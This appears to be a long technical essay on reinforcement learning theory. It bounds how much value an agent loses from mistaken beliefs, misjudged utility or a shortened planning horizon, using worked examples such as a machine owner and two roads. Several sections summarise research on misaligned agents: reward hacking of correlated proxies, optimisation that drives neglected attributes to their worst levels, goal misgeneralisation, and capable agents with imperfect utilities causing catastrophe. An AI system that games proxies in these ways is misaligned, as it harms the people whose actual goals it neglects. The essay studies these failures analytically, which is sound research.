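V̂(s) = max [ r + γ · Σ (P̂(s′) − P(s′)) V̂(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′) V̂(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for an agent that knows the true probabilities P but has the altered reward

r + γ · Σ (P̂(s′) − P(s′)) · V̂(s′)

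The same values solve both equations, and the same actions achieve the maximum. So a policy that is best in the wrong model is also best in the real world under a different reward function. A false belief about what follows an action has the same effect as a bonus or penalty for taking it.

This bonus or penalty is at most γk/(1−γ), the scaled belief error x, by the same step as in the proof of the simulation lemma. At γ = 0.99, each unit of belief error can have the same effect as 99 units of utility error. Belief error carries this extra factor of the horizon because a mistake about the next state concerns everything that state leads to, rather than one step's reward, as a mistake about utility does.

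The ignorant owner of the machine underestimated the risk of a hard day by 0.009 and valued a working machine at 91.0. The altered reward for a hard day is therefore 1 + 0.99 × 0.009 × 91.0, or about 1.81. Someone who knows the true risk, and for whom a hard day is really worth 1.81, would run the machine exactly as this owner does, so the belief error of 0.009 has the same effect on decisions as a utility error of 0.81.

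A reward of 1.81 lies outside the scale from 0 to 1, so an owner with true beliefs must make the mistake some other way, such as by undervaluing gentle days. Hard running is worth 50.3, so the owner prefers it only if they value a gentle day at about 0.50 or less. The correct value is 0.8, so the utility error is at least about 0.30. If the owner also overrates the broken machine by the same amount, an error of 0.20 is enough, which is still more than twenty times the belief error of 0.009. By the general bound, a loss of 29.7 at this discount factor requires a utility error of at least 0.149 in any problem.

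Replacing e with x in the bound for utility gives 2x · V_max, which is twice the simulation lemma's bound and so too large for beliefs. The two roads that attained the sharp bound show why. The traveller's false beliefs amount to a penalty of x per step on the good road and a bonus of x per step on the bad one, but only until the road ends, whereas a utility error of x in every situation would go on doing damage forever. A road lasts V_max/(1+x) steps on average after discounting, so the sharp bound is 2x · V_max/(1+x).

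A misjudged utility can't always be translated into a false belief about what comes next. In the example with two actions and a single possible observation, no such belief can be false, yet the agent loses 2e at every step. More generally, beliefs about the next state affect a choice only if some states are worth more than others, whereas an agent can misjudge utility anywhere. The altered reward is also an unusual utility because it depends on the true probabilities. If the machine became more fragile and the owner's belief stayed the same, the bonus on hard days would grow. Within a single fixed world, though, the ignorant owner and the one with the unusual utility behave alike, so it is hard to infer an agent's beliefs or its utility from its behaviour.

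### Both errors at once

Real agents may well have false beliefs and a misjudged utility together, and one might fear that the errors multiply. In the worst case they don't even add up fully. For an agent with both errors, Lobel and Parr prove that

value error ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−e)/(1−γ(1−k))

in the notation used here, which simplifies to

value error ≤ V_max · (x+e)/(1+x)

While the two copies of the agent are together, their rewards differ by at most e. After they part, the false belief alone can make their rewards differ by 1, the maximum, so a utility error can't increase that difference. In the worst case, the copies are together for 1/(1+x) of the discounted time and apart for the remaining x/(1+x), so the average difference is e/(1+x) + x/(1+x).

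The older simulation lemma gives V_max · (x+e) for the same case, so the correction is again to divide by 1+x. Tětek and colleagues also treat agents with several failings, but they add the separate bounds on the loss, which counts some of the damage twice. With γ = 0.99, k = 0.005 and e = 0.05, adding the separate bounds gives 76.2 per cent of V_max, while doubling Lobel and Parr's bound gives 72.9 per cent.

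A small change to the two roads shows that an agent can lose this much. Road A now gives a reward of x+2e per step and ends in the rich place, but the traveller thinks it gives x+e and ends in the poor place. Road B gives no reward and ends in the poor place, but the traveller thinks it gives e per step and ends in the rich place. Both roads then look equally good, with a value of V_max · (x+e)/(1+x). Road A is really worth twice that and road B is worth nothing, so a traveller who takes road B loses the full value of road A. The reward per step on road A cannot exceed 1, so the example requires x+2e to be at most 1. When x+2e equals 1, the loss is all of V_max.

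An agent therefore still has some guarantee exactly when x + 2e < 1. At γ = 0.99, an agent with k = 0.005 loses its guarantee once e reaches about 0.25.

### What is an error of 0.01 in utility?

An error of 0.01 in beliefs and an error of 0.01 in utility have different units, although the comparison so far has treated them as the same size. The belief error is a probability, which means the same thing in every problem. The utility error is a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible utilities, and that distance depends on which situations one includes. If the scale includes a catastrophe, everyday matters may occupy only a small part of it, and an error of 0.01 may be large compared with what is at stake in the agent's ordinary decisions.

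Tětek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that losses should be judged against V_max or against the most that is attainable in a concrete case. These two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose an agent must always choose between something worth 0.02 and something worth nothing, and thinks both are worth 0.01. It may choose the worthless option every time, losing only 2 per cent of V_max but all of the value it could have attained.

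Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give a less artificial case. Their agent moves among three states. In the common state nothing happens, and the agent usually waits there a long time before moving on. It then reaches a state that is only a means to an end and has a reward of −1. From there it can either stay and collect −1 again or go on to the goal, which has a large reward, M, and leads back to the common state. The best policy is to keep cycling through the three states, and the worst is to stay at the means forever.

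Suppose M = 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 per step. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the agent is right about everything except the reward at the means, which it takes to be 1 instead of −1. It then calculates that a full round earns about 0.21 per step and staying at the means earns 1 per step. So it stays there and gets −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

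This doesn't contradict the bound. The example uses the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum, but the share 2e is the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's error is 2/21, or about 0.095, so it can lose at most 19 per cent of the scale. It loses 5.6 per cent, which is all that the best policy would earn, because the agent can reach the goal only rarely. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind ends up with the worst policy however slightly its reward mixes means with ends, provided the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

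They also explain why one might expect this sort of error. Someone who dislikes vegetables may order them to be healthy. An observer who takes the choice as evidence of taste will conclude that vegetables are good in themselves. In their model of human choice, people compare options partly by the future they expect from them, and a standard method of learning rewards from such choices can recover the value of each state instead of its reward. The resulting utility is systematically wrong, with the largest errors at the states that matter most as means to something else.

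### Leaving something out

A utility function can also be wrong because it ignores a feature. Suppose the correct utility is a weighted sum of two features, each between 0 and 1, and the agent neglects the one with weight w while the other has weight 1−w. Adding the same constant to the utility of every situation changes no choice, so we can assume the agent always gives the neglected feature a value of 1/2. Its utility is then wrong by at most w/2, so the loss is at most w as a share of V_max, and it can be that large.

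The loss can be nearly as large as the weight on the ignored feature. With w = 0.1, an agent that ignores the second feature will prefer an option with features (1, 0) to one with (0.99, 1). The correct utilities are 0.9 and 0.991, so the agent loses 0.091 in utility for a gain of 0.01 in the first feature.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this situation with any number of attributes and find a much worse outcome. A person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot a utility that includes only some of them. More of every attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the robot has to trade attributes off against one another. If the robot's optimisation converges to a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources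 to raise an included one, which would increase its utility.

One example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best allocation gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue plus engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, it puts about 7.1 into each of those two and nothing into the others, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the platform starts with high diversity and well-being, so its true utility first rises as the system trades these for revenue and engagement, then levels off and falls.

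Here the loss is moderate because nothing falls below zero. Their main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. It assumes that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad, which holds, for example, when each further unit of an attribute brings less and less benefit but its cost doesn't shrink. The loss then has no limit, because full optimisation of an incomplete utility will end at or below any given level of utility, however low, if at least one neglected attribute can fall far enough.

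The theorem is consistent with a largest loss of 2e · V_max because utility in this model isn't confined to a scale from 0 to 1. A 0-to-1 scale would have to extend down to the worst level of the neglected attribute. As that level falls, the attribute takes up more of the scale, its weight w approaches 1, and the bound allows the agent to lose nearly everything. So we can't assume e is small just because the agent's utility includes most of what matters.

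Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two measures that would help. If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its present level, every gain in the robot's utility is a real gain for the person. They admit this is difficult, because the robot must hold fixed a large set of things that nobody has listed for it. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the robot's utility so that it mentions whatever matters most at the moment. The two measures together converge to the best state, under some assumptions about the shape of utility and costs.

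### Accurate on average

The bound assumes that the utility is nearly right in every situation, including those nobody has encountered. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that in many realistic cases the utility an agent pursues differs from the correct one by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They argue that people choose a proxy for what they want by thinking about ordinary behaviour. A planner might use average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes, because the two go together in ordinary traffic.

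In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) describes two ways such a utility can go badly wrong in situations the agent didn't learn from. First, the agent may never have encountered something harmful, such as lava, and so have no reason to avoid it. Second, something may be good in small amounts but bad in large ones, as with persuasion. If the agent has seen only small amounts, it may conclude that more is always better.

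Laidlaw and colleagues therefore replace the uniform error with a correlation. They require the agent's utility to correlate with the correct one across the situations visited by a base policy, such as typical human driving. They trained agents to optimise such utilities in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, as well as in a language-model task and a simple grid world. In each case, the correlation broke down under optimisation, and the agent scored lower on the correct utility than the base policy.

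Suppose the base policy spends one ten-thousandth of its time in a situation whose correct utility is 0. The agent thinks the utility is 1 but is right about everything else. Its average error under the base policy is then 0.0001, but e is 1. Because the error makes the situation look attractive, the agent will go there and stay if it can, and it will then get no utility.

An average error can still give a guarantee if the agent's policy is also kept close to the base policy. Suppose the agent's utility has mean squared error ε under the base policy, and the agent's policy visits no situation more than C times as often as the base policy does. Under the agent's policy, the mean squared error is then at most Cε, and the average error is at most √(Cε). In the example, C is 10,000 and ε is 0.0001, so both bounds equal 1 and the guarantee is empty, as it should be. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee,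 Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an argument of this type for one-step choices to turn the average error of a learned reward into a bound on the loss.

Lee and colleagues first subtract any error that is the same for all the actions available in a given context, since it can't affect the choice among them. For example, a reviewer who marks every answer to a hard question two points too low still picks the best answer. In a longer process, an error that is the same in all states is still harmless, but one that varies from state to state can affect the choice, because the agent's actions influence which states it reaches.

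Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the agent for departing from the base policy. They measure the departure by the chi-squared divergence, which becomes large when the agent spends much time where the base policy rarely goes. They prove that the agent's own utility minus a suitable penalty is a lower bound on the true improvement over the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the weight of the penalty as the spread of the agent's utility under the base policy times √(1−r²), where r is the correlation. This factor shrinks slowly as r rises, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 44 per cent of the full penalty, and even 0.99 leaves 14 per cent.

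Other measures of accuracy have similar problems. One is pairwise error, which measures how poorly a learned utility compares pairs of options. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that no bound on the loss based on this error holds across all problems, even with a further term for how far the chosen policy departs from the base policy. A small squared error also doesn't imply a small pairwise error, since tiny mistakes can reverse the order of options that nearly tie. When a system generates several answers and keeps the one its learned utility rates highest, the bound on the loss in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) grows with that utility's largest error.

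Good average performance is no better as evidence than good average accuracy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training that accepts any policy whose average value is close to the best. Such training may accept a policy that pursues a substitute goal if situations where the substitute and intended goals require different behaviour are rare in training, because the policy then loses little value on average. The agent can then do badly when those situations become common. Training that minimises the largest expected loss over all situations rules such policies out.

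The original comparison still holds for errors with a known maximum. Over a long horizon, an agent can lose far more value from a belief error than from a utility error of the same numerical size, and the translation explains why. But neither the bounds nor the translation can determine which error will be larger in practice, and the work on uneven errors gives good reason to expect that the maximum utility error is often large. The belief error k is also a maximum, and an agent's model of the world is likely to be worst where it has the least data. If both maxima are near 1, the agent can lose everything from either error, and the bounds no longer rank the two. They therefore don't support the general claim that misjudged utility is less dangerous than mistaken beliefs.

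### When knowledge makes things worse

One can even argue that an agent with a badly misjudged utility does less harm if it is also ignorant. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment and maximises a stand-in for the correct utility, where both utilities depend only on outcomes. They measure how many bits of information the agent's utility contains about the correct one, without assuming that the error is small anywhere.

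Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that know nothing about what is wanted. One follows a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment. The other knows the environment perfectly and maximises an arbitrary utility. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary utility would rearrange the world to suit it, and little that people value would probably survive. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between these two outcomes. They argue that, in complex environments, a sufficiently capable agent will tend to fall below that threshold unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the correct utility. An agent whose capabilities are limited by the right amount can produce valuable results with the same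 imperfect utility.

The machine example shows a mild version of the same effect. An owner who knows the true risk of a breakdown but thinks a gentle day is worth less than 0.50 runs the machine hard every day and gets 50.3, which is less than the 60.2 an owner gets by tossing a coin every morning to choose between hard and gentle use.

The argument assumes that random or simple behaviour is safe. That is plausible for the untrained robot, since doing anything at all takes skill, but less plausible for someone pressing buttons at random in the cockpit of an aircraft in flight. Ignorance offers less protection against a misjudged utility when harm can easily happen by accident.

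## Should an agent with a poor model look less far ahead?

False beliefs become more harmful as the horizon grows, so an agent that distrusts its model might plan as if the future mattered less than it does. But undervaluing the future can also lose a lot of value. Whether it helps overall depends on how inaccurate the agent's beliefs are and what they are wrong about.

From here on, γ\* is the correct discount factor and γ is the one the agent plans with. V_max is still 1/(1−γ\*), and the value loss is still measured with γ\*.

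### The price of impatience

Tětek and colleagues treat the worst case as an optimisation problem to find the most value an agent can lose when its only fault is that γ is below γ\*.

Let d_t be the expected reward at step t under the best policy minus the expected reward at that step under the agent's policy. Each d_t lies between −1 and 1. The agent prefers its own policy, so by its own discounting the differences can't add up to more than zero:

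Σ γᵗ · d_t ≤ 0

The loss is the same sum with the correct weights, Σ γ\*ᵗ · d_t, and the task is to maximize it.

Suppose we raise the difference at a late step j by a small amount ε and lower it at an earlier step i by γ^(j−i) · ε. The two changes cancel in the agent's sum, but the later one weighs more in the correct sum because γ\*^(j−i) is larger than γ^(j−i), so the loss increases. We can repeat this until every early difference is −1 and every late one is +1, except for at most one step with a value in between. In the worst case, then, the agent gets full reward at first and none afterwards, while the best policy does the reverse.

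The switch comes where the agent is indifferent between the two, which is the half-life of its own discounting. This is the number of steps h for which γʰ = 1/2, or h = −1/log₂γ. Half of the total weight the agent gives to the future lies before this point and half after it. Under the correct factor the later part is worth γ\*ʰ · V_max and the earlier part (1 − γ\*ʰ) · V_max, so

largest loss ≈ (2 · γ\*^(−1/log₂γ) − 1)/(1−γ\*)

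The formula is approximate only because h is seldom a whole number. The simplified version in Tětek and colleagues' paper is missing the minus sign in the exponent. The sign is needed because an agent with the correct discount factor (γ = γ\*) loses nothing, whereas the formula without the sign gives a loss of three times V_max instead of zero.

For γ\* = 0.99, an agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.98 can lose about 42 per cent of V_max, and one that plans with 0.9 can lose about 87 per cent. Suppose an agent must choose between two jobs. One pays 1 a day for 35 days and then nothing, and the other pays nothing for 35 days and then 1 a day forever. At 0.98 the first job is worth 25.3 and the second 24.7, so an agent that plans with 0.98 chooses the first. At 0.99 the first is worth 29.7 and the second 70.3, so that choice loses 40.7, or about 41 per cent of V_max, which is close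 to the 42 per cent above.

When both discount factors are close to 1, the share of value lost depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two effective horizons. An agent that looks half as far ahead as it should can lose around 40 per cent, whether the correct horizon is 100 steps or 10,000. Tětek and colleagues don't work out the loss from looking too far ahead, but say the same method covers it. In that case, the best policy brings rewards earlier than the agent's policy does, and an agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.995 when 0.99 is correct can lose about 50 per cent.

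### When a shorter horizon helps

Even so, impatience can be useful to an agent with false beliefs about the future.

The two roads from the worst case for false beliefs are an extreme example. With γ\* = 0.99 and k = 0.005, the traveller thought the roads equally good, took the worthless one and lost 66.2. If the same traveller plans with 0.98, the good road looks worth 19.9 and the bad one 9.8. The traveller is still wrong about the destinations, but they now count for less than the reward along the good road, which the traveller predicts correctly. The traveller therefore takes the good road and loses nothing. Any reduction in the discount factor would have broken the tie.

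In the machine example, planning with a lower discount factor helps only one of the two owners. At 0.99, the owner who overestimates the risk of a breakdown runs the machine gently and loses 11.0. At 0.95, the same owner runs it hard, because the exaggerated danger is too far off to affect the choice, and this happens to be the best policy in that case. The owner who underestimates the risk already runs the machine hard at 0.99. A lower discount factor only makes that choice look better, so the loss stays at 29.7.

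So a shorter horizon protects an agent against imaginary long-run dangers and prizes, but it doesn't help an agent that has overlooked a real one. Neither owner can tell from their own beliefs which mistake they have made.

### The best horizon for a given error

We can still ask which discount factor gives the best guarantee when all we know is the size of the belief error. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, give an argument that splits the loss into a part due to impatience and a part due to the model. It has three steps:

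- Count the best policy's rewards with γ instead of γ\*. Its value falls by at most 1/(1−γ\*) − 1/(1−γ), which is the same as (γ\*−γ)/((1−γ\*)(1−γ)).
- Still counting with γ, the agent's policy falls short of this by at most the bound for false beliefs, worked out at γ.
- Count the agent's policy with γ\* again. As no reward is negative, its value can only rise.

The loss is therefore at most the sum of the first two amounts. Putting in the sharp bound for false beliefs gives

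value loss ≤ (γ\*−γ)/((1−γ\*)(1−γ)) + (1/(1−γ)) · 2x/(1+x)

where x is the scaled belief error at the agent's own discount factor and must be at most 1. Here are the two terms for γ\* = 0.99 and k = 0.01, as shares of V_max.

| Agent's γ | From impatience | From false beliefs | Largest loss guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.98 | 50% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.975 | 60% | 22% | 82% |
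| 0.95 | 80% | 6% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 2% | 92% |

An agent that plans with the correct discount factor has practically no guarantee on how much value it will lose. If it plans with 0.975 instead, which shortens its effective horizon from 100 steps to 40, it is guaranteed to lose no more than about 82 per cent. This is a modest improvement in the guarantee, and the agent may not do better in the particular world it faces.

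The sum simplifies to V_max minus (1/(1−γ)) · (1−x)/(1+x), so the last expression is how much of V_max the agent is sure to keep. For small k, this is largest when x is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, which means an effective horizon of about 0.41/k steps. That is roughly 41 steps with an error of 1 in 100, and over 400 with an error of 1 in 1,000. If the correct horizon is shorter than this, the agent gains nothing by shortening it further. For example, an agent with k = 0.001 and γ\* = 0.99 should plan with 0.99.

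A misjudged utility never justifies a shorter horizon on these grounds. It adds 2e/(1−γ) to the bound, so the agent is guaranteed to keep (1−2e)/(1−γ). If e is below 1/2, this amount grows with γ until γ reaches the correct discount factor. Looking less far ahead reduces the loss from the misjudged utility, but it gives up good rewards faster.

The first term overstates the worst-case loss from impatience. It is 60 per cent at γ = 0.975, but an agent with true beliefs can lose only about 52 per cent. Tětek and colleagues also notice that adjusting the discount factor can improve the guarantee, and they add the exact worst-case loss from impatience to the model term at γ. For the case in the table, their sum would be about 74 per cent. This is too low to be a guarantee, as the example of the two jobs can show if we shorten the wait to 11 days and add false beliefs.

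The first job now pays 1 a day for 11 days and then nothing, and the second pays nothing for 11 days and then 1 a day forever. At every step the agent wrongly believes there is a 1 per cent chance that the first job turns into a permanent income, and a 1 per cent chance that the second collapses for good. Planning with a discount factor of 0.975, it values the jobs at 20.5 and 19.5 and takes the first. Their true values are 10.5 and 89.5, so it loses 79 per cent of V_max. The sum fails because it measures the harm from false beliefs with the agent's discount factor, and that harm is larger under the correct factor. The cruder bound of 82 per cent allows for this, and the example shows that it could not be much lower.

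### How the best horizon grows with data

The calculation so far takes the belief error as given. An agent that estimates its model from observations has another reason to be careful about a long horizon, which Jiang and colleagues compare to overfitting. Someone who tries many curves on a few data points will find one that fits the noise, and an agent that searches many policies will likewise find one that looks good because of accidents in its data.

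By their first theorem, the discount factor γ controls how many policies could be optimal when the rewards are fixed and the transition probabilities can be anything. At γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). As γ increases, the set of potentially optimal policies gains members and never loses any. Near γ = 1, with S states and A actions, the set contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies, unless the highest reward is available in every state. For 10 states and two actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024.

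The proof that none leave gives every state an extra chance of staying where it is, which slows the world down. With the right chance, a patient agent in the slower world values every policy as an impatient agent does in the original one, apart from a constant factor. So a policy that is best for some short horizon in one world is also best for any longer horizon in a slower version of that world.

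The second theorem turns this into a bound on the loss. Suppose the agent knows the rewards and has seen n outcomes of every action in every state. Let N be the number of policies that could be best at γ. Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

value loss ≤ (γ\*−γ)/((1−γ\*)(1−γ)) + (2/(1−γ)²) · √(ln(2·S·A·N/δ)/(2n))

The first term is again the loss from impatience. The second grows with γ, because the horizon and N both increase with it, and shrinks as the data accumulate. The bound is therefore lowest at some intermediate discount factor, which moves towards γ\* as n increases.

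As a source of numbers the theorem is nearly useless. With 10 states, two actions, γ\* = 0.99, 1,000 observations of every action in every state and 95 per cent confidence, the best choice of γ guarantees the agent only about 2 per cent of V_max. The second term has the squared horizon of the simulation lemma, with all its overcounting. What the theorem offers is a prediction about direction: more data should favour a longer horizon. (A third theorem drops the assumption that the agent knows the rewards. It replaces the count of policies with a measure of how well their values can fit random noise, and this measure rose with γ in simulations, though Jiang and colleagues don't prove that it must.)

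They tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated Markov decision processes with 10 states and two actions. Each action led to five of the ten states with random probabilities, average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct discount factor was 0.99. For each process they generated 1,000 data sets of 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories of 10 random actions each, so the smallest data sets had 50 observations to cover 20 combinations of state and action. The agent used the observed frequencies as its model, found the best policy in that model for each of eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and collected rewards in the true process.

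The best discount factor was well below 0.99 and rose with the amount of data. Averaged over all processes, it stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, which corresponds to an effective horizon of less than three steps in problems where the correct horizon was 100. The best factor also rose with the amount of data within almost all the individual processes, so the trend doesn't come from averaging. In a similar test, raising the discount factor kept improving the agent's policies as measured in its own model, but in the true process they improved only up to a point and then got worse.

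Horizons this short are probably due in part to the kind of problem. When every action can send the agent to any of half the states, today's choice has little influence on where it will be in a few steps, so an agent with a short horizon loses very little value. It would lose much more in a process with a slow, irreversible danger, like the machine. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (2016), Jiang, Singh and Tewari assumed an accurate model and identified properties of the rewards and transitions that limit how much value is lost by planning with a short horizon.

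The 2015 experiments include a case where the agent has an accurate model but can't search it completely. UCT, a planning method, samples possible futures from the current state and effectively builds a rough local model from them. On the RockSample benchmark, where episodes usually last hundreds of steps, UCT did best at an intermediate depth of at most 20 steps. The best depth increased as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

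An agent can try to choose which discount factor to plan with by cross-validation. It builds a model from part of its data, finds a policy for each candidate γ, and evaluates the policies with the correct factor in a second model built from the remaining data. In the random processes, planning with 0.3 did poorly when data were plentiful and planning with 0.99 did poorly when they were scarce, while cross-validation came close to the best fixed factor at every sample size. Jiang and colleagues warn that the method is biased, because a model built from a small validation set is less random than the world, so a short-sighted policy may do well in it.

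### Tetris with a short horizon

Before these experiments, Petrik and Scherrer's *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (2008) reported that lowering the discount factor had a large effect in the video game Tetris, where the player arranges falling pieces to complete and remove lines. A line counts the same whenever the player removes it, so the natural discount factor is 1. With that factor, their program removed about 4,000 lines per game. With a factor between 0.84 and 0.88, it removed a little more than 20,000, compared with about 6,000 for the best earlier results from methods of this type.

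The program's model of Tetris was correct. Its errors came from approximating the values of positions with a simple formula, because the game has too many positions to compute the value of each. These errors compound over time in much the same way as errors in a model.

Petrik and Scherrer first tried to explain the improvement with the usual bounds. One part of the loss comes from lowering the discount factor and has the form already given. The other comes from the approximation, and its standard bound grows with the cube of the effective horizon if the error in each round of the calculation also grows with the horizon. The sum of the two is smallest at an intermediate discount factor, which is near 0.8 in one of their examples, where the correct factor is 0.9.

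They then argue against their own explanation. In any fixed problem, the true loss from approximation can't grow faster than the horizon, because values can't grow faster than the horizon either. The standard bounds grow much faster, so they overstate what the agent gains by shortening its horizon. For a version of blackjack with a discount factor of 0.999, they say the bounds could overstate it by a factor of 1,000. Lobel and Parr later corrected the same problem in the simulation lemma. A trade-off calculated from a loose bound will give too short a horizon. If we replace the sharp model term in the table with twice the simulation lemma's bound, the recommended effective horizon falls from about 41 steps to about 25.

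Their second explanation is that Tetris rarely gives a reward. A line has 10 squares and a piece has four, so removing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, whereas the approximation introduces errors at every step. Heavier discounting should then remove more error than reward. This is plausible, but like the first explanation, it doesn't account for the size of the effect in Tetris. Their illustrative calculation assumes that the correct discount factor is 0.99, and in that case the argument predicts an improvement only if the approximation error is at least 40 per cent of the highest possible value.

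### Long plans without built-in caution

Researchers now often treat lowering the discount factor as a form of regularisation, meaning a restriction that keeps a learner from fitting limited data too closely. A single lower factor shortens the planning horizon even where the agent's model is good. Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the horizon separately for each state. The agent learns how much model error accumulates around a state and looks further ahead where the error is smaller. In their experiments, these agents learned good policies more efficiently than agents that planned without this adjustment or used no model.

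The strongest evidence against routinely keeping plans short comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record and can't try anything out. Most methods are deliberately cautious, either penalising actions that the record doesn't cover or letting the agent simulate only a few steps with its model. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their program, NEUBAY, trains 100 models on the record, picks one at random for each simulated future, and looks for a policy that does well on average across the models. The simulations commonly ran for 64 to 512 steps.

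NEUBAY had the best average score on seven of 33 data sets of simulated robot tasks, and three of those seven improvements were statistically significant. Averaged over whole groups of tasks, it scored lower than the best cautious methods that use a model.

| Group of tasks | Data sets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
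| Adroit (robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY did comparatively well on data sets of poor behaviour, where caution keeps the agent close to bad examples, and badly on most data sets that covered only a narrow range of behaviour. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each data set by checking performance in the real task, which is common practice in the field but impossible for an agent that has only the recorded data.

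More surprisingly, NEUBAY performed much worse when its imagined futures were cut short. It normally ends each imagined future when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the record. When Ni and colleagues lowered this threshold to a level of disagreement exceeded by 1 per cent of the record, the average score on the D4RL locomotion tasks fell from 80.1 to 45.1. At a level exceeded by 10 per cent, it fell to 22.5.

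This is compatible with the case for short horizons because it concerns the number of steps an agent imagines, rather than its discount factor. An agent that stops imagining after 10 steps uses a learned guess for the value of everything that would follow. With a discount factor of 0.99, that guess still has 90 per cent of its full weight after 10 steps, but only 13 per cent after 200. The guess tends to be too high because the agent looks for actions with high estimated values, which favours overestimates. Imagining fewer steps makes the agent rely more on this guess and less on its model, but the agent remains just as concerned with the distant future. Lowering the discount factor reduces the weight of both the guess and the model's predictions of later rewards.

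Ni and colleagues themselves recommend lowering the discount factor if the estimated values remain too high. Their results are evidence against a fixed limit on how many steps an agent simulates, and they show that long plans can work with a learned model if the agent stops where the model becomes unreliable. The results don't show that an agent with a poor model should plan with the correct discount factor.

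## Why is the actual loss often smaller than the bound?

The bound on the machine owner's loss is 94.2, but the actual loss is 29.7, mainly because the owner correctly estimates the value of running the machine gently.

The bound depends only on the largest belief error and the discount factor, so it has to cover the worst arrangement of errors, rewards and actions possible at those values. Most problems have some feature that rules out this arrangement.

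### Errors in places the agent never goes

The proof of the simulation lemma split the value error by combining the model's probabilities with the true values. One can also combine the true probabilities with the model's values:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ · Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V̂(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The last sum contains the same value error one step later, in the situations that the policy really leads to. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives an exact formula:

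value error = γ · Σ N(s) · Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V̂(s′)

Here N(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s in the world. Over all states, these numbers add up to the effective horizon. When the owner runs the machine hard, 50.25 of the 100 discounted days are working days. The false belief adds 0.811 to the owner's estimate on each working day, and 50.25 × 0.811 gives the value error of 40.7.

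A model error affects the value of a policy in proportion to how often the policy leads to situations where the model is wrong. Suppose an agent's forecasts are completely wrong about what follows an earthquake and right about everything else. The chance of an earthquake is 1 in 100,000 on any day, whatever the agent does. Then k is 1 and the worst-case bound is uninformative. But at γ = 0.99, the expected discounted number of earthquakes is only about 0.001, and each can distort the value estimate by at most 99. The value error is therefore at most about 0.1, and the loss at most about 0.2, out of a maximum possible value of 100.

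An error in the model matters only to the extent that the best policy or the agent's chosen policy visits the situation where it occurs. If neither policy reaches any situation with an error, the agent loses nothing. But errors that make a remote situation look attractive will also lead the agent there.

Guarantees based on data often don't account for how frequently the agent encounters each situation. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) bounds the loss of an agent that learns from a fixed record, using the number of observations of the least-tried action in any state. If the record contains 10,000 trials of every action except one, which has 25, the part of the bound due to scarce data is 20 times what it would be with 10,000 trials of every action. The bound is the same even if a sensible policy would never use that action.

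### When the best action has a clear lead

An agent loses value only if its errors change what it does. Let η be the largest error in the agent's estimate of any action's value, assuming optimal actions afterwards. The errors can lower the best action's estimated value by at most η and raise another action's by at most η, so the agent still chooses correctly wherever the best action's true value exceeds every other action's by more than 2η. If it chooses correctly in every state, the loss is zero.

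Running the machine hard for a single day is worth 0.592 less to its owner than running it gently. An owner who believes that the risk is 0.003 instead of 0.01 overvalues the hard day by 0.99 × 0.007 × 80, or 0.554. Because this error is less than 0.592 and the owner values gentle running correctly, the owner still chooses gentle running and loses nothing, although the general bound for k = 0.007 is 82. An owner who believes that the risk is 0.001 overvalues the hard day by 0.713, and so wrongly chooses to run the machine hard.

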